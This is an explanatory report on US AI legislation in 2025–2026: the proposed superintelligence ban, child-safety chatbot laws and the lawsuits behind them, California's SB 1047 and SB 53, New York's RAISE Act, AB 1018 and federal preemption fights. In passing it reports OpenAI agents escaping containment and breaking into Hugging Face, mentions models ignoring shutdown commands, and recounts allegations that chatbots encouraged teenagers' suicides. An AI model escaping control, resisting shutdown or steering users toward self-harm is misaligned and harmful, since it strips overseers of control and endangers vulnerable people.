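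Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23, 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. The first test is easier to meet than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because a system would only have to match human performance, not exceed it.

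Nobody could develop or deploy such a system. The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules, so a president could prolong it by leaving the department's posts empty. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

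The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad.

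Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Fortune, which carried the report, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

Critics say the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points to the bill's list of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Sanders and Casar said in their own press release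 that current models can do both. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

The objection is strong because it relies on the sponsors' own words. The sponsors could reply that existing models are the ones that escaped, so a ban should cover them. Their summary also lets the department supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which implies that a company might be able to make a banned system legal again. But a company can't safely keep running a system unless it knows whether that system breaks the law, and the word "greatly" doesn't help much with that.

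In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" that would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, but leave out most of the other traits. He said it might attract Republicans. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed back to the original bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

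### Where AI safety advocates agree

Labor and AI safety advocates often ask for the same kind of law to protect different people.

| Demand | Labor's main purpose | AI safety advocates' main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | To make AI companies and employers pay for harm to workers and the public | To make frontier developers more careful about catastrophic risks |
| Whistleblower protection | To protect any worker who reports harmful uses of AI | To protect frontier developers' employees who report dangers |
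| State authority | To keep and extend state laws on work | To keep state laws on frontier models |
| Testing | To find hazards before and during use at work | To find dangerous abilities before release or internal use |

A broad whistleblower law could protect both warehouse workers and OpenAI engineers, and unions and AI safety advocates can oppose the same preemption bill. It is harder to address both groups' concerns with the same tests, because an evaluation that shows a model can't help someone make a virus won't show whether it schedules nurses unfairly.

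AI safety advocates have less reason to care about electricity prices or who builds a data center. A company could use union labor, pay for its own clean power, get the neighbors' consent and still train a model that nobody can control. But a data center moratorium would limit computing power, so advocates who want to stop AI development might welcome it, while those who want the United States to stay ahead of China might oppose it.

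The superintelligence ban would affect job protection more than anything in the AFL-CIO's program would. Employers couldn't replace workers with AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, because no company would be allowed to build it. Construction unions would still lose work during the pause, since companies that can't train larger models need fewer data centers.

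## Why did child safety become the common ground?

Nearly every camp gives the same reason for regulating the chatbots that children use, although unions and AI safety advocates often support the same law for different reasons. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still want a company held responsible for a teenager's death. Even Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted child safety.

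### The families

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic and sexual attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. According to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Padilla's office, she alleges that the company drew him in with addictive design and inappropriate material, and that the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" seconds before he died.

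Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his death, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. The next month, OpenAI and Meta announced changes to how their chatbots respond to teenagers in distress.

By March 2026, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, according to a coalition letter signed by the privacy group EPIC (2026). The letter also cited OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. That figure doesn't measure whether the chatbot helps or harms them.

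Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025. Bereaved parents returned in October, when Hawley introduced the GUARD Act with cosponsors from both parties, and again in April 2026 to watch the Judiciary Committee approve it.

State attorneys general then went to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Florida has also sought to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That restriction would affect far more than teenagers' chatbots, and many AI safety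 advocates would like it to apply to every frontier developer.

### Why these cases persuade

AI safety advocates who warn of extinction are asking senators to act on a forecast, whereas Garcia was describing something that had already happened to her son. Even a senator who doubted that the chatbot caused his death could find it hard to tell her that the company had no responsibility to him.

Child safety advocates can also draw on existing law. Companies already have duties not to sell dangerously defective products or mislead their customers, and lawmakers have long protected minors more strictly than adults. Courts still have to decide how those duties apply to chatbots. No comparable body of law sets how much risk of a catastrophe a frontier developer may impose on everyone else.

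Both parties also regret how they handled social media. Senator Blumenthal told the Judiciary Committee that he was "done with 'trust us'", according to his office. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, often says that social media companies used children as "guinea pigs". Lawmakers who think they waited too long to act on social media are less willing to wait for better evidence about chatbots.

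The evidence so far is mixed in quality. The lawsuits contain detailed allegations about a small number of deaths. In The Hill's *The AI law moratorium isn’t dead yet*, Steyer cited his group's findings that three-quarters of teenagers had used AI companions, and that companions it tested engaged in sexual role-play, claimed to be real and gave out a recipe for napalm. Tests like these show what a product will do when someone tries to elicit harmful responses. They don't measure how many children are harmed, but this evidence may be enough for a legislator deciding whether to require basic safeguards.

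### Encode and the 77 groups

On May 21, 2025, the day before the House passed the moratorium, 77 organizations asked congressional leaders to reject it. The children's advocacy groups Common Sense Media and Fairplay led them, along with the Young People's Alliance and Encode. Encode works on AI safety more broadly and has backed a law on AI and nuclear weapons.

The letter warned that the moratorium would leave AI companies with "no rules, no accountability, and total control", according to Common Sense Media (2025). The laws it described as at risk included those on sexualized AI companions, social media algorithms and whistleblowers. AI safety advocates also care about whistleblower laws, but the letter's argument was about children. Encode's Adam Billen talked about states' power to protect the public, and Fairplay's Haley Hinkle about families.

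The letter defended every state law on AI, so Encode could protect rules on frontier models without persuading 76 other organizations that those models might cause a catastrophe. But none of those organizations had promised to keep fighting if Congress spared the laws they cared about.

Encode's record suggests that its concern for children is sincere rather than cover for another agenda. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation had earlier led more than 30 organizations in pressing the House to pass two bills against sexual deepfakes. In 2026 Encode spent months fighting OpenAI over a children's measure in California that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

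### OpenAI and Common Sense Media in California

Governor Newsom signed the first state law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. The same month he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which Common Sense Media had cosponsored and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

Both sides then prepared ballot initiatives. Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems, while OpenAI's mostly restated existing law, CalMatters (2026) reported. Each specified that whichever got more votes would prevail. On January 9, 2026, the two organizations unexpectedly merged them into a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the strongest of its kind in the country, and Steyer said competing measures would only have confused voters.

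Many of his former partners were dismayed. John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, objected that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the child and consumer advocates who had been lobbying alongside him. Bennett also said that changing the measure later would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, didn't want to put rules for such a fast-changing technology into the state constitution.

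The most serious objections concerned lawsuits. The measure defined "severe harm" as physical injury linked to suicide or violence, which excluded most damage to a child's mental health. It also would not have let parents or children sue under it. Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns* quotes Billen, who read the measure's definition of encrypted content as an attempt to stop families from using "their dead children's chat logs" in court. This is an opponent's interpretation of a technical clause, but chat logs have been key evidence in the families' lawsuits.

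On February 12, Fairplay (2026) and Encode welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go through with the measure. They were less sure a month later, when more than two dozen organizations complained that OpenAI had paused its campaign without formally withdrawing. Billen said OpenAI was keeping $10 million in the campaign committee as a threat to legislators. If they passed a bill the company disliked, it could still pay to collect signatures.

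They passed one anyway, though OpenAI eventually supported it. Senator Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Common Sense Media endorsed their effort in March, and the legislature approved the bill 39–0 and 64–4 on August 31, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office. Newsom signed it on September 10.

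*OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) presents the bill as building on the company's earlier work, including the ballot measure. The bill and the measure overlap on age checks, audits and advertising. But Adam's Law lets families sue over several kinds of violation, which the measure's critics had wanted most. The companies also won concessions. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated an exclusion from the law because it doesn't allow users under 18.

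Adam's Law also requires companies to assess risks before releasing a new companion chatbot, report incidents and submit to independent audits. AI safety advocates want much the same procedures for frontier models. The dangers are very different, but a legislature that has already voted for pre-release assessments may find it easier to do so again.

| Measure | Main requirements | Enforcement | Outcome |
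|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Remind minors that they are talking to AI, keep sexual content from them, and have a plan for users who mention suicide | Families can sue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | Check ages, prevent simulated romance with minors, and undergo independent audits | State attorney general | OpenAI abandoned its campaign in early 2026 |
| Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Check ages, assess risks before release, give parents control of settings, and undergo independent audits | Audits go to the attorney general; families can sue over some violations | Signed September 10, 2026 |
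| GUARD Act | Verify every user's age and keep AI companions from minors | Criminal penalties | Passed a Senate committee 22–0, but did not become law before the midterms |

### Agreement without a federal law

In Congress, agreement about children has produced many lopsided votes but no law on companion chatbots. The GUARD Act went to the Senate floor in the spring of 2026, but House leaders put off any action on AI until after the midterms.

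A broader package on children's online safety passed the House overwhelmingly on June 29, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee then approved four bills of its own by voice vote, including the Kids Online Safety Act and a chatbot bill that Ted Cruz, the moratorium's champion, helped rewrite. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Members of both parties want to protect children, but they still disagree about what companies should have to do, even when a committee vote is almost unanimous.

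### How a carve-out divides a coalition

The popularity of child safety also gives supporters of preemption something to bargain with. A bill that blocks every state AI law antagonizes parents, unions, musicians and AI safety advocates. If its sponsors exempt child safety laws, parents' groups can claim a victory and stop fighting the bill, and senators who opposed it to protect children lose their stated reason to vote no. The sponsors give up little, since most of them didn't much want to block those laws. The remaining opponents then have to defend rules on frontier models without the parents who made the best case to the public.

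Blackburn's compromise with Cruz on the moratorium nearly worked for about a day in June 2025, until she abandoned it. Common Sense Media (2025) acknowledged after the vote that the moratorium had looked as if it might survive just hours earlier. Blackburn said she objected to the compromise's wording, so its failure doesn't show that a more carefully drafted offer would fail.

Some child-safety campaigners would be hard to win over with a carve-out for children's laws alone. When Steyer warned in July 2025 that the moratorium might return, he defended children's laws but also praised New York's safeguards for the most advanced models, Kentucky's protections against discrimination by state agencies and Tennessee's law on copying musicians' voices. Six months later, though, he made a separate deal with OpenAI that left his allies out. He evidently thought the deal would get children most of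 what they needed, and a future carve-out would probably appeal to campaigners for the same reason.

The White House made a larger offer in June 2026. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies. This would give campaigners new federal laws rather than just sparing state ones. It also closely resembled what Blackburn had wanted a year earlier. Congress had not enacted the deal when it left to campaign for the midterms.

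### Who has to prove their age?

Free-speech groups objected to the White House's offer because of its child-safety half. To treat children differently, a company has to find out who is a child, which usually means checking adults as well. The GUARD Act would require chatbots to verify every user's age. Spitfire News points out that some age checks require people to upload government IDs, that hackers have already stolen such data from tens of thousands of people, and that a database linking names to internet use would threaten anonymity. Critics quoted in The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* consider the bill's language too broad.

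LGBTQ advocates fear that a company facing penalties for harming minors may block anything sensitive to be safe, including information about sexuality or gender that a teenager can't ask for at home. Much would depend on who enforced the law. Spitfire News accuses Blackburn, a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, of strongly implying that the bill's real purpose is to keep children from becoming transgender. If progressives help pass such a bill, the Trump administration may get to interpret it.

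Supporters reply that children are dying. Blumenthal called the GUARD Act "a matter of life or death", and Joe Allen of Humans First dismissed the backlash against age checks more crudely. The sponsors of Adam's Law answer more practically that their law relies on a signal giving a user's age bracket, so chatbot companies don't have to collect IDs. Its list of harmful outputs includes self-harm, sexually explicit material and romantic role-play, but not discussion of LGBTQ subjects. These provisions address the privacy objection better than the speech objection, because companies could still block too much out of caution.

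The disagreement also exists within the new alliances. At the Humans First town hall in Manhattan in March 2026, almost everyone raised a hand to say they were worried about mass surveillance. The organizers mentioned only briefly that they also supported DeSantis's AI bill in Florida, which critics opposed because of its age checks.

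## Have AI ethics and AI safety groups come together in the state legislatures?

In the spring of 2023, AI ethics advocates publicly accused the Future of Life Institute of fearmongering. By September 2025, the institute, privacy groups, unions and campaigners against biased algorithms were all supporting a California bill on catastrophic AI risk. But few AI safety groups have backed the anti-discrimination bills that matter most to ethics advocates.

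### The quarrel of 2023

When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, it cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper by Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, as evidence that AI poses profound risks. The institute shared some of their concerns, asking whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and insisting that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. But it also asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might one day outsmart and replace them.

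The researchers whose paper the letter cited replied on March 31. They agreed with several of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, they also criticized the institute as "longtermist", meaning that it gives great weight to the distant future, and associated it with a vision in which people "become radically enhanced posthumans, colonize space" and create trillions of digital people. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

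AI ethics advocates mainly objected that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. An essay in Scientific American lists examples, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of wages. The advocates also suspect that this distraction benefits AI companies, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Bender was still making this argument in May 2026, when she called the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

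The Future of Life Institute's first response did little to answer them. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. This probably reassured businesses, but AI ethics advocates most wanted to regulate those systems. The institute gave a better answer that October, when it and the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode) published a joint letter asking for three federal policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

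AI safety advocates also argue that governments can't wait for proof of a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by nearly 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may turn out to be useless, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes this passage.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from immediate harms in survey experiments published in 2025. People who read headlines about AI catastrophes became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislatures, which have limited time and may treat one AI law as enough for the year.

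Loss of control has also become harder to dismiss as imaginary. The OpenAI agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she signed the reply. The break-in was far less serious than extinction, but it was a present harm caused by AI that its developer had failed to contain.

### SB 1047

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the first major test for the two sides. The bill covered AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. He later extended it to versions of those models that a company had fine-tuned, or trained further, for more than $10 million.

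Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training a model, be able to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, but not discrimination.

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write and promote it. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, were worried about catastrophe, while the third, Economic Security California Action, works mainly on economic inequality. Its director, Teri Olle, said it was "long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable" for its influence and unchecked power, according to Senator Wiener's office. She could support the bill for that reason without believing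 that AI might cause human extinction.

Most AI ethics groups stayed out of the debate over California's SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, lists about 40 supporters, mostly AI safety groups and small technology companies. The list also includes the state council of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and a chapter of the progressive network Indivisible. Two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, offered support only if Wiener amended the bill. No group that works mainly on algorithmic discrimination had taken a position by then. The National Organization for Women and SAG-AFTRA later asked Governor Newsom to sign the bill.

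The organized opposition came from industry. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024), while Anthropic became more supportive after Wiener accepted several of its amendments. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9 the next day.

Newsom vetoed Wiener's bill on September 29, objecting that it regulated models by size without considering whether they were involved in "critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data". AI ethics advocates often similarly argue that the law should focus on what a system does to people. The California Chamber of Commerce had also complained that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications", but a year later it led the opposition to a bill on those applications.

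### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had opposed the bill. The group recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener used some of its ideas in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto.

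SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must explain how they decide that a model has become dangerous, whether they use outside evaluators, and how they protect model weights from theft. They must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. The bill doesn't set a specific safety standard, so a company can choose a weak one, but it must do so publicly. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

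To satisfy industry, Wiener dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030. He also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside auditors and testers. He agreed to keep confidential companies' assessments of models they use internally, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer.

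New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote it, and Bores later ran for Congress while the AI industry spent heavily against him. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of the bill with the text of California's SB 53. She signed the bill on December 19 after legislators agreed to pass amendments that moved it much closer to SB 53.

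| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act with agreed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage, besides computing power | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the strictest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
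| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's legislators kept their 72-hour deadline and won a new office to oversee the law. Developers in New York will also have to describe their safety measures "in detail", while California requires them to describe only their general approach. But both governors removed the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, which AI safety advocates had wanted most.

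OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the RAISE Act after Hochul signed it. In California, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before its final passage, arguing that it would legally require what the leading companies already did voluntarily. Anthropic warned that without such a law, competition might tempt these companies to cut back on safety.

The Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill unless Wiener made further changes. They thought a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also argued that a revenue test would miss some of the risk because a small company could build a dangerous model, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their criticism of the revenue test is reasonable, though AI safety advocates would want to fix the problem by covering more companies.

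### Who supports both kinds of law?

SB 53 also had a much broader coalition than SB 1047. Its supporters included Common Sense Media, Oakland Privacy, the California Federation of Labor Unions and TechEquity Action, which campaigns against biased algorithms in housing and employment. A comparison with AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions that the legislature considered the same year, can help show whether AI safety groups supported AI ethics groups in return.

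Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan authored AB 1018, and TechEquity Action and SEIU California sponsored it. They wanted to regulate software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018*, they cited lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances. The bill would have required developers to test their systems for such disparities, and would have let people affected by a decision correct wrong information and appeal.

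Legislative committees list the organizations that register a position on each bill. The table shows some of the most revealing.

| Organization | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 | AB 1018, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Sponsor | Support |
| SEIU California | Support | Support | Sponsor |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Support | Support |
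| TechEquity Action | Not listed | Support | Sponsor |
| Common Sense Media | Not listed | Support | Support |
| California Federation of Labor Unions | Not listed | Support | Support |
| Encode | Sponsor | Sponsor | Not listed |
| Future of Life Institute | Not listed | Support | Not listed |
| Anthropic | Not listed | Support | Not listed |
| EPIC | Not listed | Not listed | Support |
| University of California | Not listed | Support | Oppose |
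| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Oppose |
| TechNet | Oppose | Oppose unless amended | Oppose |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |

SB 53 and AB 1018 each had more than 50 supporting organizations, but only the first six in the table supported both. There may be a seventh, if "Tech Oversight California" on one list and "Tech Oversight Project" on the other are the same organization. None of the six is mainly an AI safety group. The unions, privacy groups and economic justice campaigners joined the AI safety groups in supporting SB 53, but the AI safety groups did not support AB 1018.

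These lists are imperfect evidence, because a group can help privately without registering or take a position after the committee publishes its analysis, and small organizations often ignore bills outside their field. Encode's absence is still surprising. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, and AB 1018 might have affected courts' use of similar tools, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025).

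The University of California's positions on SB 53 and AB 1018 are easier to understand. SB 53 set up a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably at the university. AB 1018 would have cost the university's health system an estimated $42 million at first and about $24 million afterwards.

Labor's own bill on workplace AI, SB 7, had separate sponsors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* lists them as the state labor federation and the Teamsters. The bill, called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have required human oversight when employers used AI to discipline or fire people. It passed the Assembly 45–17 and the Senate 28–9, the Office of Senator McNerney reported, but Newsom vetoed it two weeks after signing SB 53. Its author, Jerry McNerney, tried again in 2026 with a narrower bill, SB 947, which passed the Senate 29–9 and reached an Assembly committee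 in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026).

### What brought them together

AI ethics and AI safety groups had nearly the same opponents. Nine business groups opposed SB 53 outright or unless amended, and eight of them also opposed both SB 1047 and AB 1018. They fought independent audits in the two 2025 bills, SB 53 and AB 1018, and largely succeeded. Wiener dropped audits from SB 53, while Bauer-Kahan delayed them until 2030 for developers in AB 1018 and dropped them for companies that only use the software. AI ethics advocates who had lost to TechNet over audits could easily sympathize with AI safety advocates who had lost the same argument.

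The two sides also shared allies in Sacramento. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that made outside audits mandatory in SB 1047 and later approved SB 53 by 10 to 0. Wiener, who wrote both bills, voted for AB 1018 in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Economic Security California Action and SEIU California supported all three bills, so they could introduce groups to each other that might otherwise have had little contact.

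The 2025 federal moratorium gave AI ethics and AI safety groups another reason to cooperate because it threatened both kinds of state law. In the *AB 1018 Letter of Support* (2025), EPIC and other groups had already cited a "Federal pullback from safety guardrails on AI" as a reason for California to act.

Some of SB 53's provisions were useful to both sides. Transparency had been one of the demands in the Stochastic Parrots team's reply. SB 53 also reserves three seats on the CalCompute planning board for labor and three for experts such as ethicists and consumer advocates, which gives these groups a say in how the state would use the computing cluster. The whistleblower rules are less useful to AI ethics advocates because they cover only employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents, and only when those employees report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. An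 engineer who found that a model discriminated against Black patients would have to rely on older labor law for protection.

### What keeps them apart

Laws against biased decisions have many more opponents than laws on frontier models. More than 60 organizations opposed AB 1018, including hospitals, insurers, doctors, credit unions and local chambers of commerce. The bill would have affected thousands of employers and public agencies, and the State Water Board worried that the bill's definition of an automated decision system might include Excel workbooks. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to a few very rich companies, one of which wanted the law.

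The Chamber's coalition argued that letting people opt out of automated decisions or appeal them would often be unworkable, and that mandatory audits would create a "costly cottage industry". Bauer-Kahan removed the right to opt out and exempted generative AI, but still had to pause the bill in September 2025. TechEquity's Samantha Gordon complained of "massive industry opposition to these basic rights" in the *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office. Bauer-Kahan revived a much narrower version of the bill in August 2026, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). It died without passing the Senate, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

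California passed SB 53, a law on AI catastrophes, while its bills on discrimination and automated firing failed. There is little sign that SB 53 caused those failures, though an AI ethics advocate could see the outcome as the distraction they had warned about. Bauer-Kahan had introduced similar bills in 2023 and 2024, before SB 53 existed, and neither became law. The number and variety of AB 1018's opponents explain its defeat better.

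Colorado shows that such a law can be hard to keep even after it passes. In May 2024, it became the first state with a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, which EPIC (2025) compares to AB 1018. As enacted, the law required companies that build or use AI for important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

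Trump singled out Colorado's law in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, arguing that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups. Many conservatives agree with him, including some who want strict rules for frontier developers. An AI safety group that endorses a law like Colorado's may therefore lose Republican allies. The effective altruist essay on politicization advised AI safety advocates to keep their distance from AI ethics for this reason, and some may have taken that advice when AB 1018 came up.

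AI ethics advocates are also suspicious of AI safety groups' funding. Mitchell told Reuters in 2023 that the pause letter promoted a set of priorities "that benefits the supporters of FLI", and the Musk Foundation was one of those supporters. Moskovitz has funded AI safety groups and invested in Anthropic, so when those groups and Anthropic endorse the same bill, a civil rights organization may reasonably wonder whose interests the bill serves. AI safety advocates can point out that most of the industry's trade groups opposed the same bill.

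AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own field. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, examined more than 6,000 papers from machine learning and language conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and that a small share of papers accounted for most of the links between the two. These findings may not apply to lobbyists, because the study covers only people who write technical papers. Lobbyists may find it easier to cooperate because they only have to agree on a bill.

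A federal deal could further divide AI ethics and AI safety groups. Congress could adopt rules like SB 53's and, in exchange, block state laws on automated decisions. SB 53 already allows California to accept a federal standard in place of its own reporting rules if that standard is at least as strict, and Anthropic told legislators that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level". Most AI safety groups could accept such a deal and keep much of what they had won in California and New York, but TechEquity would lose the chance to try again to pass AB 1018.

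## How did the fight over state laws continue after the vote?

After the Senate removed the preemption clause from the bill, supporters of preemption spent the next 17 months trying other routes, including a defense bill, an executive order, lawsuits and several legislative drafts. By December 2026, Congress had neither overridden the states' AI laws nor passed a law on frontier models.

### The defense bill

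Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than 60 years, so legislators often attach unrelated measures to it. On November 18, 2025, Trump complained that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine" and called for "one Federal Standard", as quoted in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). He suggested putting the standard in the defense bill.

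Sacks led the effort to preempt state AI laws, with support from Republican leaders in Congress. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for it, according to a Bloomberg report that Insurance Journal (2025) reprinted. The provision would have halted state efforts to hold companies responsible for harm from AI products. Some versions would have replaced those efforts with a narrow set of federal standards.

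Many of the summer's opponents objected again. On November 25, 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. They came from 32 states, three territories and the District of Columbia. One was from Louisiana, the home state of Speaker Johnson and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise. They defended much the same state laws as in the summer, and the association's summary mentions none on catastrophic risk. More than 270 state lawmakers also objected, JURIST reported. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, members of Congress said the 99–1 vote had sent "a clear, bipartisan message".

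Hawley pointed out that most of the states protecting children from AI had Republican majorities. "Why would we want to cut their legs out from under them?" he asked, according to The Washington Stand.

Unlike Trump's budget bill, the defense bill needed 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats had more power over it. Members of the armed services committees in both chambers also resisted including preemption. On December 2 Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, but said Republicans were looking at other places. The final text, more than 3,000 pages long, came out that Sunday without preemption, MeriTalk reported.

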